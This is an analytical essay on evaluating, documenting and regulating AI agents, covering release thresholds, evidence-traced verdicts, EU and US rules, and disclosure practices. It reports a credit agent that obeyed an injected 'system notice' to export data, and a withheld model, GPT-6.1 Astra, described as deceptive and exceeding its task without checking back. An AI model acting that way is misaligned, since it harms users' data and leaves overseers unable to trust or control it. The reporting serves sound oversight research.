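A threshold of 80% needs a justification, and the costs of the possible mistakes can supply one. Acharya, Al Amin and Qin (2026), in *Structure Before Intelligence*, calculated a threshold this way for single results instead of whole agents. Their control software releases a result only if the estimated probability that it is wrong is below

*p*\* = cost of withholding / (cost of a wrong release + cost of withholding)

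The loss from withholding a result is set at 30, and the harm from releasing a wrong one at 150. A wrong release also leaves the user without a correct result, so its total loss is 180, and the ratio of the two losses is 30/180, or one sixth.

By the same formula, the shop's 80% criterion makes sense if a wrong result costs four times as much as passing the request to a clerk. If it cost nine times as much, the criterion should be 90%, and the agent would not meet it.

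Acharya and colleagues tested their software on two automated analyses, one of data from a published genetics study and one of a simulated epidemic. Each was meant to produce two results. The researchers planted faults such as wrong values and outdated inputs, and used a separate program to check which results were correct. Before the evaluation, they fixed the rules, cost weights and main comparisons and stored digital fingerprints of them so that later changes would be detectable. They planned 960 runs: 300 without language models, 120 with different cost weights, and 540 in which language models could choose repairs and review releases.

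The table compares four ways of controlling release, each tested on 60 cases with 120 requested results. The researchers added the last two after seeing the main results, so the 960 runs do not include them.

| Release control | Wrong results among those released | Correct results delivered, of 120 | Extra checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 37 of 120 | 83 | 0 |
| Risk estimate, including evidence from earlier steps | 0 of 106 | 100 | 248 |
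| Check every result | 0 of 119 | 112 | 359 |
| Random checks | 3 of 111 | 101 | 251 |

The fixed rules required extra checks when a warning value reached 0.5, but the value never got that high. The researchers had noticed this during development and left the threshold unchanged. Recording the date a threshold was set prevents people from changing it later, but does not ensure that it was well chosen.

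Using the risk estimate to choose what to check required 31% fewer checks than checking everything, but produced 12 fewer correct results. The experiment was too small to show that the estimate chose checks better than chance. Language models did not improve on the control software. As reviewers, they approved all 846 results they saw, including 132 wrong ones across the three models. However, they were instructed to approve any result without an open problem, so this did not test their judgement.

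Acharya and colleagues warn that their count of zero wrong releases is not a guarantee. If the 119 results had been independent, the upper bound on the rate of wrong releases would be 2.5%. But the 60 cases came from only 16 groups of related cases, and 16 groups with no wrong releases would, on their own, support an upper bound of 17%. Both figures apply only to this artificial mix of faults. The team also designed both the faults and the checks meant to catch them.

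### Tracing a verdict to its evidence

A reader who disagrees with a release decision needs to find the result that determined it. *EIO-Agents* (Bousetouane, 2026) proposes a record format that breaks an evaluation into claims. Each claim records whether the agent passed or failed on one defined behaviour at a particular point, with a citation to the evidence. Software then derives a verdict of PASS, REVIEW or BLOCK.

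An automatic BLOCK requires a proven failure or a use that the company has prohibited. A failure counts as proven only if a program or a person, not a model, decided the claim. The evidence must also show what the agent did, for example through a record of its tool call, because a malicious message from a user proves only that someone attempted an attack. If the observation captures only part of the behaviour in question, it must recur in every retest. A panel of models can trigger REVIEW, which leaves the decision to a person, but even a unanimous panel cannot trigger BLOCK.

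In the main example, an agent that assesses credit applications produced 243 claims over 40 turns of conversation. These led to 12 findings, of which only one was proven. The agent received a message containing a supposed system notice with instructions to export data to an outside email address, and it made the tool call. It did so again in all five retests, so the verdict was BLOCK. The format also rejected 49 of the model panel's claims because they cited no admissible evidence. Of these, 43 relied on quotations that were not in the sources.

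An agent that grades exams also followed a planted instruction and received the same readiness score, 49 out of 100. It did not repeat the behaviour in five retests, so its verdict was REVIEW. Five clean retests are weak reassurance because they are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%, and the agent had already failed once. The format keeps the original failure in the record for the human reviewer.

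Bousetouane also changed the credit agent's verdict from BLOCK to PASS in a copy of the record, and three separate checks detected the change. These checks compare the record with its evidence, so they cannot show that the evidence came from a real run. The examples show that the format works as designed, but not that companies make better decisions with it. Bousetouane works for ProofAgent.ai, which maintains the format and made the software that tested the three example agents.

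For the refund agent, the payment system's log of three blocked attempts would be strong evidence because it records what the agent tried to do. If a model flagged a reply for promising too much money, that would be a reason for a person to read the reply.

### The decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests. The company had planned to launch the model in October, according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its original task without checking back for directions. Going beyond the task is a serious fault in a model meant to work alone, and observers had expected a major improvement especially on tasks without human assistance, as Gangwar (2026) writes in *OpenAI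 cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*.

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, adds that the model scored poorly on alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend, and was more prone to deception than earlier models. Jackson gives no scores, no maximum acceptable rate and no date on which OpenAI set one, so readers cannot tell whether the model missed a fixed threshold or OpenAI's staff weighed the results and decided against release.

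News reports also differ on what OpenAI decided. Gangwar calls it a cancellation, while the Associated Press's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) describes a delay over concerns that OpenAI's researchers raised. According to Jackson, OpenAI plans to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model, so both descriptions may be partly right. In a published decision record, OpenAI could have stated which version it rejected and what a successor would have to achieve.

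OpenAI has been more open about thresholds for dangerous abilities. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the earlier GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. The company defines this as the ability, with the right tools and access, to find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. OpenAI therefore had to add stronger safeguards, and it released the model that month. A threshold of this kind is little help for decisions like the one on GPT-6.1, which concerned what a model tends to do.

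A model is used before its public launch. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, places alignment tests and close monitoring at the stage when the company's own staff use a model, and further protections at outside release. A decision record should therefore name the stage it covers, since a company may withhold a model from customers but keep running it internally.

### Fixed thresholds or judgement case by case

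Jackson thinks OpenAI probably made the right decision but objects to a private company making it. The company had a financial incentive to release, some users responded to the delay by promising to switch to a competitor, and rivals may be less cautious. Jackson wants governments to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release. A published threshold would be a smaller step, but it would let outsiders notice when a company released a model that didn't meet the company's own standard.

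However, fixed thresholds cover only what someone thought to measure, and their level can be arbitrary. In the AgentStripes assessment, lowering the minimum safety score from 2 to 1 would change the final level of 13 of the 30 agents, whereas varying the scoring weights and credits changed the level of at most one. Naik and colleagues set all of these numbers by their own judgement. Fixing a threshold in advance still requires judgement, and the main difference is that it is exercised before the results are known.

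OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day the company confirmed the GPT-6.1 decision, calls for structured safety documentation before developers continue certain kinds of training on their most advanced models. Ideally this would be a safety case, a comprehensive argument from evidence about risk, as in aviation or nuclear power, though OpenAI describes this as an aspiration. Unlike a number, a safety case can explain why the tests cover the relevant dangers, but it also lets a skilled writer explain away a bad result.

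Judgement and fixed thresholds work best together if judgement can only make the outcome stricter. People should be able to hold back an agent that has met every threshold, because they may have noticed a danger that the tests missed. Releasing an agent that has missed a threshold should require a recorded exception, like those Mavračić's Policy Cards use for permissions, that also lists any conditions on the release.

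### The refund agent's card and decision

A decision record should state who made the decision, which version and evidence they considered, what conditions they set, and what would trigger a new test or a withdrawal. AgentStripes has useful rules for when results expire. A result lapses with each new release of the agent, ratings based on runs also lapse when the underlying model service changes, and no one may reuse a result older than twelve months without a new assessment. Developers can dispute a rating, and the report keeps both the dispute and the response.

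Withdrawn releases should also stay in the record. Acharya and colleagues' fixed rules released 37 wrong results, then retracted seven of them when new evidence arrived. The researchers still counted all 37 as released, because someone could have used the seven before they were retracted.

The completed card combines the shop's results with its decision. All of its contents are invented.

| Field | Refund agent |
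|---|---|
| System | Agent that reads orders, writes replies and issues refunds; the harness exports the versions, settings and run dates |
| Tester | The shop (first-party evaluation) |
| Tasks and runs | 200 requests, five runs each, 1,000 runs in all |
| Outcomes | 900 passed, 60 failed, 40 crashed |
| Reporting rule | Crashes count as failures: 90% success (93.75% without the crashed runs) |
| Repeated success | 150 of 200 requests passed all five runs, before the audit |
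| Grader audit | 6 of 100 rechecked passes were wrong; no failures rechecked |
| Audited success | 84.6%, roughly 79% to 88% from the audit's sampling error |
| Verification cost | 2 minutes per check; about 3.5 minutes per request including corrections, against 10 by hand; share of errors that clerks catch not measured |
| Authority limit | Refunds over 100 dollars need approval, enforced by the payment system; promises and split payments not addressed |
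| Test of the limit | 40 large requests, at most 200 runs; 0 unapproved refunds paid, 3 attempts blocked |
| Not measured | Severity of errors, reliability of the agent's confidence, effect of rephrased requests and failing tools |
| Success criterion | At least 80% after the audit: met |
| Payment criterion | Unapproved refunds in under 1% of large requests, with 95% confidence: not shown; upper bound 1.5% if all runs were independent, about 7% from 40 requests |
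| Decision | Release on condition that a person approves every refund |
| Decided by | The shop's manager, on the date of signature |
| New test | After any change to the model, harness, tools, refund policy or limit, and after twelve months at the latest |
| Withdrawal | If any refund goes out without approval |

This decision is not an exception to the payment criterion, because the agent does not get the authority that meeting the criterion would justify. Small refunds need approval too, because the shop has not tested whether the agent could get around the limit by splitting a payment. Each check takes 2 minutes, so the arrangement still saves most of the clerk's time.

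The payment system now has to hold every refund until a person approves it, and the shop should test that hold directly before release. To get the missing evidence about the 100-dollar limit, the shop has to run the 259 additional large requests in a test environment with the original limit in place, and include customers who insist or lie. Daily use under the new rule cannot provide this evidence because the agent can no longer pay refunds alone. A person has to approve every refund until the shop has run all 259 requests without an unapproved payment.

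## What laws and official standards require to be written down

In December 2026, the main AI laws would probably not have required the card that the invented shop wrote for its refund agent. The EU's AI Act reserves its strictest documentation rules for "high-risk" systems in fields such as hiring, education, law enforcement and credit, and a shop's refund agent is unlikely to count as high-risk.

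A statute binds everyone within its scope, while a voluntary code or standard binds only those who adopt it. Guidance explains how to meet a duty without adding to it, as the *Technical documentation guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, does for the AI Act. Most of the European duties require a company to keep records for a regulator but not to publish them.

### High-risk systems in the European Union

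The rules for high-risk systems are law but do not apply yet. An amending regulation, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed them before the first were due to take effect in August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety rules. The law firm Cooley, in *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026), attributes the delay mainly to the lack of finished technical standards for showing compliance. These standards are still being developed, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

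The main duty falls on the provider, usually the company that develops the system and puts it on the market. Under Article 11 of the Act, the provider must write technical documentation before release and keep it up to date. The documentation must allow national authorities, and the outside bodies that certify some systems, to judge whether the system complies. Providers must keep it for ten years (Hogan Lovells, *Technical documentation obligations for AI providers*), but Article 11 doesn't require them to publish it.

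These rules cover an agent as a whole system if its use is high-risk. Annex IV lists what the documentation must contain, including the system's version, how its software components fit together, and any models or tools from other companies. It uses the word "datasheets" for the description of training data. The provider must also record the test procedures, data and metrics, explain why the metrics suit the system, and include the test logs. The people responsible must date and sign every test report.

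Suppose the shop sold a similar agent for sorting job applications, with the same test results as the refund agent. Article 15, reproduced in Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems*, would require the shop to declare the agent's accuracy and the accuracy metrics in the instructions for customers. The Act does not define accuracy for an agent, so the shop could declare 90%, 93.75% without the crashed runs, or 84.6% after the audit, and name a metric to match. An authority with the test logs could calculate the first two figures, but a customer with only the instructions could not.

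Article 9 of the Act also comes close to setting a release criterion. It requires providers to test a system before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". A provider cannot set its threshold after seeing the results, but it can choose an easy one beforehand, such as 60%, as long as the threshold suits the system's purpose and the remaining risk is acceptable.

The Act is less specific about authority limits. Article 14 requires that people be able to override the system's output and stop the system, with more oversight for more autonomous systems. The provider must describe these measures, but neither Article 14 nor Annex IV requires a list of actions that need approval or a count of the times the system tried to exceed its authority.

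The requirements also omit how long checking takes. The Act comes closest in its rules on identifying people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for police and border control. The system's logs must identify the two people but need not record how long they spent on the match.

Agents usually contain models and tools from several companies, so the provider may not have all the information about the system. The amended Article 25 requires a written agreement in which suppliers specify the information and technical access they will give the provider of a high-risk system. If a company turns someone else's system into a high-risk one, the original provider must disclose known limitations and failure modes, unless it had clearly ruled out that change.

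Deciding which harness updates matter is also a legal problem. According to Cooley, a system already on the market when the rules start to apply can stay there without new obligations until its design changes significantly.

### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the one inside the refund agent. They have applied since August 2025, and the EU has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Under Article 53, a model's developer must document its testing and evaluation results and show them on request to national authorities or the AI Office, the EU's regulator for these models. The developer must also tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do. The only document the developer must publish under Article 53 is a summary of the training content. Open-source models are exempt from the first two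 duties unless they pose a "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models.

The level of detail also depends on whether a model has systemic risk. Annex XI sets the minimum contents. For most models, these cover design, training data and energy use but not test results, even though Article 53 mentions evaluation results for every model. Only developers of models with systemic risk must describe their evaluation criteria, metrics and results in detail.

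The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply. Its transparency chapter, which includes a documentation form, applies to all general-purpose models. Signing the code does not conclusively prove compliance, and developers who don't sign must show compliance by other means.

The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's code applies only to models with systemic risk, but it asks for more about evaluation than any other official text discussed here. Before putting a model on the market, a signatory sends the AI Office a Model Report, which must include:

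- all test results relevant to systemic risk, and how the signatory ran and scored the tests and drew out the model's abilities
- at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant test, which can be full traces
- the access and resources that internal and external evaluators had
- why the risks are acceptable, with what safety margin, and under what conditions that reasoning would fail
- how the signatory decided to proceed, and whether outsiders influenced the decision.

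Several of these items are rare in public reports. Staufer and colleagues, for example, found little published information about evaluators' access and resources. Random samples are especially useful because a developer cannot pick its best traces. The AI Office can also ask for more samples.

But most of this stays confidential. The AI Office receives the report with no redactions except those that national security law requires. Signatories publish a summary only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove sensitive commercial information. They don't have to write a Model Report for a model that never reaches the market, so a decision like OpenAI's to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra would not require one. They must still keep track of key decisions in case the AI Office asks.

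The chapter explicitly covers models, not AI systems, but risk assessments should consider the software that others may build the model into, and giving the model new tools can be a reason to update the report. The chapter concerns large-scale dangers, so signatories would not have to report, for example, how often their models send refunds to the wrong card.

### State laws in the United States

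California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies much more on publication. Developers of frontier models, which the law defines by the amount of computing used in training, must publish a transparency report with each new model. Those with annual revenue above 500 million dollars must also use the report to summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and explain how far outside evaluators took part, and must separately publish a framework that includes their thresholds for dangerous abilities. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, largely follows the Californian model.

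Both laws produce documents that outsiders can read, which the EU's rules mostly do not. But they too focus on models and catastrophic risks, so a buyer would not learn from either how often an agent makes ordinary mistakes or what it may do without approval.

### Continuing evaluation in US public law

The results of a test done before release can become outdated as soon as the model or its users change. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026), in *The Law of Evaluation*, argue that existing US public law already authorises evaluation that continues during use. They begin with a law school that nearly accepted a licence prohibiting any "test or review" of an AI product, but had the clause removed at the last minute. A federal agency could hardly have accepted such a clause for an important system, because its contracts must allow it to run the tests the government requires.

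In the US, a 2025 memo from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how federal agencies carry out the president's policies, sets rules for agencies that use "high-impact" AI systems. An agency must test such a system in realistic conditions before use, write an assessment of its purpose, expected benefits and risks, and monitor the system once it is in use. A reviewer inside the agency must look for gaps in the assessment. These duties apply to the system as the agency uses it, so they would cover an agent's harness and approval rules.

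OMB memos are easy to change because they rest on executive authority. The 2025 memo replaced one from the previous administration, though it kept many of the same tests. Ho and colleagues therefore also look to statutes, especially the Government Performance and Results Act of 1993, which requires agencies to set goals for their programmes, measure results with several indicators, compare them with the goals, and explain any shortfall. Applied to AI, this would mean that agencies report regularly against measures they had chosen in advance.

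Such reports could show whether using an AI system improves outcomes, which benchmarks cannot. A benchmark may show that a medical model diagnoses accurately, but evaluators need a comparison group without the model to find out whether a hospital misdiagnoses fewer patients with it. Similarly, the shop's 1,000 runs do not show whether customers get the right refund more often than they did when clerks handled every request.

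Ho and colleagues make a stronger case for the laws' authority than for their practical effect, acknowledging that the laws have so far done little to shape how agencies evaluate AI. The Social Security Administration's performance plan, for example, sets a target of 215 days for initial disability claims and emphasises automation as a way to reduce backlogs. It says almost nothing about measuring the accuracy of the automated tools, and its separate accuracy goal tracks only total over- and underpayments. The laws bind only federal agencies, so private companies could follow their example but would not have to.

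### Standards and guidance for agents

The Australian Government's addendum to its technical standard for AI has rules specifically for agents. It states that government agencies "must" evaluate agents continuously. They should measure each agent's success rate, check that it chooses the right tool and passes it the right values, and make sure it stays within its constraints and access controls. The shop's test of its 100-dollar limit would be a check of this last kind. The addendum also recommends letting agents evaluate their own output in a second stage of reasoning, which is a weak safeguard given how often model judges have approved faulty work. Its section on evaluation has no rule for publishing the results.

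In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has drafted AI 800-2, a voluntary guide to automated benchmark tests of language models. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST invited comments until 31 March 2026, and it does not appear to have issued a final version. Researchers at Princeton University commented that the draft concentrates on what models can do. They asked NIST to make reliability a separate objective, arguing that accuracy alone is not enough. A related NIST publication, AI 800-3, covers the statistical uncertainty of benchmark results and demonstrates its methods on 22 models.

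International guidance has a similar gap. A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, excludes agent evaluations because they raise extra questions about reliability, harness design and sandboxes. For these, it refers readers to AI 800-2, to a protocol by METR and to research by Rabanser and colleagues. Officials who want guidance on testing agents must therefore rely partly on an unfinished draft and research papers.

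Standards for managing AI are less directly connected to individual tests. ISO/IEC 42001, the best-known international one, sets voluntary requirements for how an organisation manages its AI, so a buyer can learn little from a company's certificate about how one of its agents performed.

### What the texts require about an agent

| Text | Error rates | Verification cost | Authority limits | Release criteria |
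|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (binding, from December 2027) | Accuracy and metrics, test logs, signed reports | No | Partly: how people can override or stop the system | Metrics and thresholds set before testing |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models (binding) | Evaluation results for the model, in detail only for systemic risk | No | No | No |
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter (voluntary) | Results of tests for systemic risk, with random samples | No | No | Acceptance criteria, safety margin and reasons for proceeding |
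| California's SB 53 (binding) | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, from large developers | No | No | Thresholds for dangerous abilities, from large developers |
| OMB memos (for US federal agencies) | Tests before use, monitoring afterwards | No | Partly: human review of decisions | Partly: purpose and expected benefit, without a pass mark |
| Australian addendum (for government agencies) | Success rate of each agent | No; only the cost and speed of its tools | Tests of constraints and access controls | No pass mark |
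| NIST AI 800-2 (voluntary draft) | Benchmark scores | Outside its focus | Outside its focus | Outside its focus |

The clearest omission is the effort needed to verify an AI system's work. Several of the texts rely on people to supervise AI, but none appears to require a record of how long supervision takes or how many errors the supervisors catch. A provider could therefore meet a requirement for human oversight by naming an employee who has far too many cases to read.

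The EU's code, which covers models, has the most detail on release criteria. Australia's addendum gives the fullest account of limits on an agent's authority but sets no threshold for release. The EU's high-risk rules come closest to covering an agent's errors, authority and release together, but they will not apply for another year.

### Do documentation duties only produce paperwork?

The 1993 performance act that Ho and colleagues recommend as a model is also good evidence for the critics. Once the government linked results to budgets, agencies learned to set goals they were sure to meet. Ho and colleagues write that the act often became "a paperwork exercise divorced from substantive improvement". Congress amended it in 2010 to encourage managers to use the data. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, later found in surveys that agencies had recently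 evaluated only a minority of their programmes and that managers' use of the information had changed little. Providers under the AI Act also set their own thresholds, so they could be tempted to choose ones they are sure to meet.

Critics also object to the cost, which falls hardest on small companies. *PASTA* (Yang, Kim and Yoon, 2026) compares commercial compliance software. Among the tools that support the AI Act and have public prices, the cost ranges from about 800 dollars a month to 170,000 dollars a year. In response to such concerns, the EU has promised smaller companies a simplified documentation form, which certifying bodies must accept.

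Cheaper tools may reduce the burden without improving the evidence. Yang and colleagues' program, PASTA, uses a language model to compare a description of an AI system with five laws, which takes under two minutes and costs about 3 dollars. Its ratings agreed fairly well with those of experts, but they are based only on what the developer has written, so an inaccurate description could still get a good rating. Templates carry a similar risk. The example safety framework that METR (2025) put in the public domain saves developers work, but it also lets them adopt commitments without much thought.

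One argument for these documents is that writing them makes developers think about their systems. Twelve practitioners who tried PASTA took 28 minutes on average to fill in its model card, and described the work as demanding but very useful for reflecting on their system's design. This supports Gebru and colleagues' hope that datasheets would encourage such reflection, though the practitioners were study volunteers and were not writing for a regulator.

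The EU's code gives a more practical reason: developers cannot reliably reconstruct the causes of a serious incident, because the relevant information may be scattered or overwritten by the time they notice it.

Ho and colleagues reply that evaluation fails when evaluators lack independence and money, and that this is a reason to fix those problems rather than stop evaluating. Their argument is persuasive but incomplete, because the 2010 reform shows how hard it is to get managers to use even the information they have.

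How easily a duty turns into mere paperwork probably depends on what it requires. A company can describe its risk process in general terms that nobody can check, but it is much harder to be that vague when it has to provide test logs, signed results or randomly chosen traces.

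## Should evaluation results be public?

Under most legal requirements to document AI systems, developers can keep their test results private. Outsiders therefore rely largely on what developers choose to publish, and developers publish little about agents.

### What developers publish now

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest count of the public information about AI agents. It covers 30 prominent general-purpose agents, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude Code and Microsoft's Copilot agents. The researchers searched public sources for 45 pieces of information about each agent, eight of which concern safety, evaluation and social impact. Across the 30 agents, they found nothing for 135 of the 240 entries on those eight items (56%), compared with 92 of the other 1,110 entries (8%).

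Only four agents had a system card that covered the agent itself and not just its model: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The developers of 25 agents disclosed no internal safety results, and for 23 agents the researchers found no information about third-party testing. Even among the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy, developers had published a safety evaluation of the agent for only 4, according to the AI Agent Index website.

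These gaps do not show that developers failed to test. Staufer and colleagues wrote "None found" when they found no public information, and "None" only when they had confirmed that something did not exist. A developer that tested thoroughly but confidentially gets the same "None found" as one that never tested. The University of Cambridge's announcement of the results, *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, describes developers as "withholding evidence" of safety practices, which the Index cannot establish. The researchers gave developers four weeks to correct the entries but received substantive comments on only four agents. The count also excludes anything published after 31 December 2025.

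The first edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), covered 67 systems at the end of 2024. Thirteen had a public safety policy, five had public information on internal safety evaluations, and six had it on external ones. A year later, the second edition also found five with internal results, but out of 30. The higher share probably reflects the choice of agents, because the second edition concentrated on prominent products, and large companies had done most of the published safety testing in the first edition too.

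Companies that develop the underlying models also publish more about capabilities than about risks. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 of them on 100 indicators of openness. Twelve published capability results, but only four published risk results when they released their main model. Two provided the code and prompts needed to repeat their capability tests, and only IBM did so for risk tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions.

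The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, but this overstates any decline in openness. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, and the researchers made several of the others stricter. Every company assessed in 2024 submitted a report, but six of the 13 assessed in 2025 did not, so the researchers had to find the information themselves. Some companies did become more secretive. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power and energy it used in training, but in 2025 it did not.

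In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an *AI Safety Index* that grades nine AI companies on information sharing. Three received a B+ or B−, and the other six received between D+ and D−. The grades cover openness in general, so they do not show whether agent evaluations in particular have become more public.

### People who rely on an agent

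One argument for publishing evaluation results is that people outside the company bear the consequences of many of an agent's errors, cannot measure those errors themselves, and would make better decisions if they knew the results.

The premise about who bears the errors is hard to dispute. When the hypothetical refund agent wrongly refuses a refund, the customer loses money. If the shop had bought the agent from another company, the shop would also lose money when the agent overpaid.

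Outsiders can measure errors in some systems but not others. Anyone with access to a public model can test it, and outsiders supplied most of the results in the EvalEval Coalition's collection. But a customer cannot send 1,000 requests through a shop's private agent. Reports of failures are no substitute for testing, because they rarely include how often people used the agent. Twenty wrong refunds could come from 100 requests or a million. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which collects public reports of agent failures, therefore warns that its records cannot support attack-success rates or vendor rankings. Some facts about a system can come only from its developer. Interviews in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* suggest that developers often give such disclosures low priority unless customers or regulators require them.

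There is less evidence that people would use the results. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) studied a form with 23 open questions that more than 300 public bodies in the United States use when they buy AI systems. They examined 39 forms completed by vendors and interviewed 19 people from vendors and public bodies. The forms often lacked the detail about evaluation that officials needed. Many vendors treated them as marketing or as a low-risk obligation, and officials struggled to interpret the answers. The forms were more useful as a starting point for conversations between buyers and vendors.

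This study shows that officials have trouble acting on vague answers, but it doesn't show that they would ignore precise ones. Asking for the number of passed, failed and crashed runs leaves less room for a sales pitch than an open text box does. However, officials need to understand the numbers to use them, and many public bodies lack technical staff.

Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) argue in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* that companies should consider whom a disclosure is for and which decisions it should inform. Both have ties to Partnership on AI, a non-profit that publishes its own recommendations on disclosure, but these questions are useful. A shop's customers mainly need to know that an agent handles refunds and how to reach a person. A business that might buy the agent needs to know its error rates and what it is authorized to do, and a researcher may need the traces.

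Most customers will never read an evaluation card, but they can benefit if a few competent people do. Liu found the ungraded runs on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard only because its maintainers had published their traces, and everyone who uses the leaderboard can now take the error into account. For publication to help in this way, the results must be detailed enough for an expert to check, and the expert's findings must have some way to reach buyers or regulators.

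### Results chosen after the fact

Another argument is that publishing only some results can mislead readers even if every published result is accurate. Developers run more tests than they publish and see the results before choosing which to release, and readers do not know what is missing.

Suppose a company builds ten versions of an agent, each of which would succeed on exactly 80% of tasks in the long run. It tests each version on a different random set of 100 tasks. The scores vary by chance, with a standard deviation of four percentage points, and the best of the ten averages about 86%. If the company publishes only that score, readers will think the agent is six points better than it is. A new test of the same version would give 80% on average. Larger tests reduce the error but do not remove it. With 1,000 tasks per version, the best score would still average about 82%.

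*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found this kind of selection on Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Its operators let some companies test several private versions of a model and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 private versions in the month before it released Llama 4.

To measure the effect of chance, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a gap of this size is unsurprising. But a company that published only the higher score would have ranked four places above where the lower score would have put the same model. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

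The size of a company's gain from submitting many versions is less clear. In one place the paper describes a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten versions, and in another a gain of about 50 points from twenty. Several of the researchers also work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. The experiment with identical copies doesn't depend on the simulation and is enough to show that selection can change a ranking.

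Choosing the best of several versions is also a normal part of development. If one version really is better and the company releases it, users benefit. Only the part of the score that came from luck is misleading, and the company can remove it by testing the chosen version again on new tasks. Another problem on Chatbot Arena was that nothing guaranteed the version on the leaderboard was the one customers could use.

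Medicine has much longer experience with selective reporting. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared published articles with US Food and Drug Administration records of 74 trials. The agency considered 38 of the trials positive, and researchers published 37 of those. Of the other 36, they left 22 unpublished and published 11 in articles that made the outcome look positive. Someone who read only the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, when the true figure was 51%.

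Trial registration is meant to prevent this. Researchers enter a trial and its main outcome in a public register before they have the results. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, examined 55 large US trials on heart disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, when registration became common, 17 showed a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with two of the 25 published later. Treatments and trial methods changed over the same period, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

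A register would work less well for AI evaluations than for clinical trials. A clinical trial takes years and needs hundreds of patients, so it is hard to run one secretly first. A developer can test an agent overnight, look at the score, and register the "planned" test the next morning. Registration is more convincing if an outside body holds the test tasks, because the developer cannot practise on them. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), the paper behind the EvalEval Coalition's system, includes a field for tests that nobody reported. It also includes one for the digital fingerprint of a confidential plan, so that readers can check the plan against the fingerprint once the developer releases it.

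A shop that publishes no scores for its agent misleads nobody by selecting a flattering one, so the selection argument is not a reason to make it publish. But if the shop announces "90% success", it should also state how many versions it tried, what other tests it ran, and how it chose the result it announced. Singh and colleagues go further and want leaderboards to publish every submitted score permanently. That is reasonable for a public ranking, where one company's selection pushes others down. It would be excessive for the many small tests that developers run while building an agent, where a count of the tests and a final test on new tasks would be enough.

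### Would the market reward openness?

Economic theory suggests that good developers will publish evaluation results without being forced to. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, argued that buyers should treat a seller's silence as bad news.

Suppose buyers know that agents' success rates are spread evenly between 60% and 100%, but no developer has published its own rate. Buyers will assume each agent succeeds 80% of the time, so every developer with a higher rate can gain by publishing it. Once those developers have published, buyers will conclude that the remaining agents average 70%, so developers with rates between 70% and 80% will publish too. This continues until every developer has published except the one with the lowest rate, which has nothing to gain by publishing.

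The reasoning depends on four assumptions, each doubtful for agents: every developer has a result and buyers know this, nobody can publish a misleading result, publishing costs nothing, and buyers draw the right conclusion when a developer publishes nothing.

- **Buyers often cannot tell whether a developer has tested.** Suppose only half the developers in the example have results, and the untested agents are as good on average as the tested ones. Developers whose rate is below about 77% can then stay silent, and buyers will assume about 77% for every silent agent.
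- **Accurate results can mislead.** The refund shop, for example, has several truthful success rates to choose from. A developer with a poor result does not have to stay silent if it can find a more flattering measure.
- **Publication has a cost.** It can reveal methods to competitors or provide evidence for a lawsuit. If the cost were equivalent to losing five points of perceived success, every developer below 70% in the example would stay silent.
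- **Buyers may not be sceptical enough.** The officials in the study by Kuehnert and colleagues had trouble interpreting the answers that vendors did give, so they may not know what to conclude from a blank.

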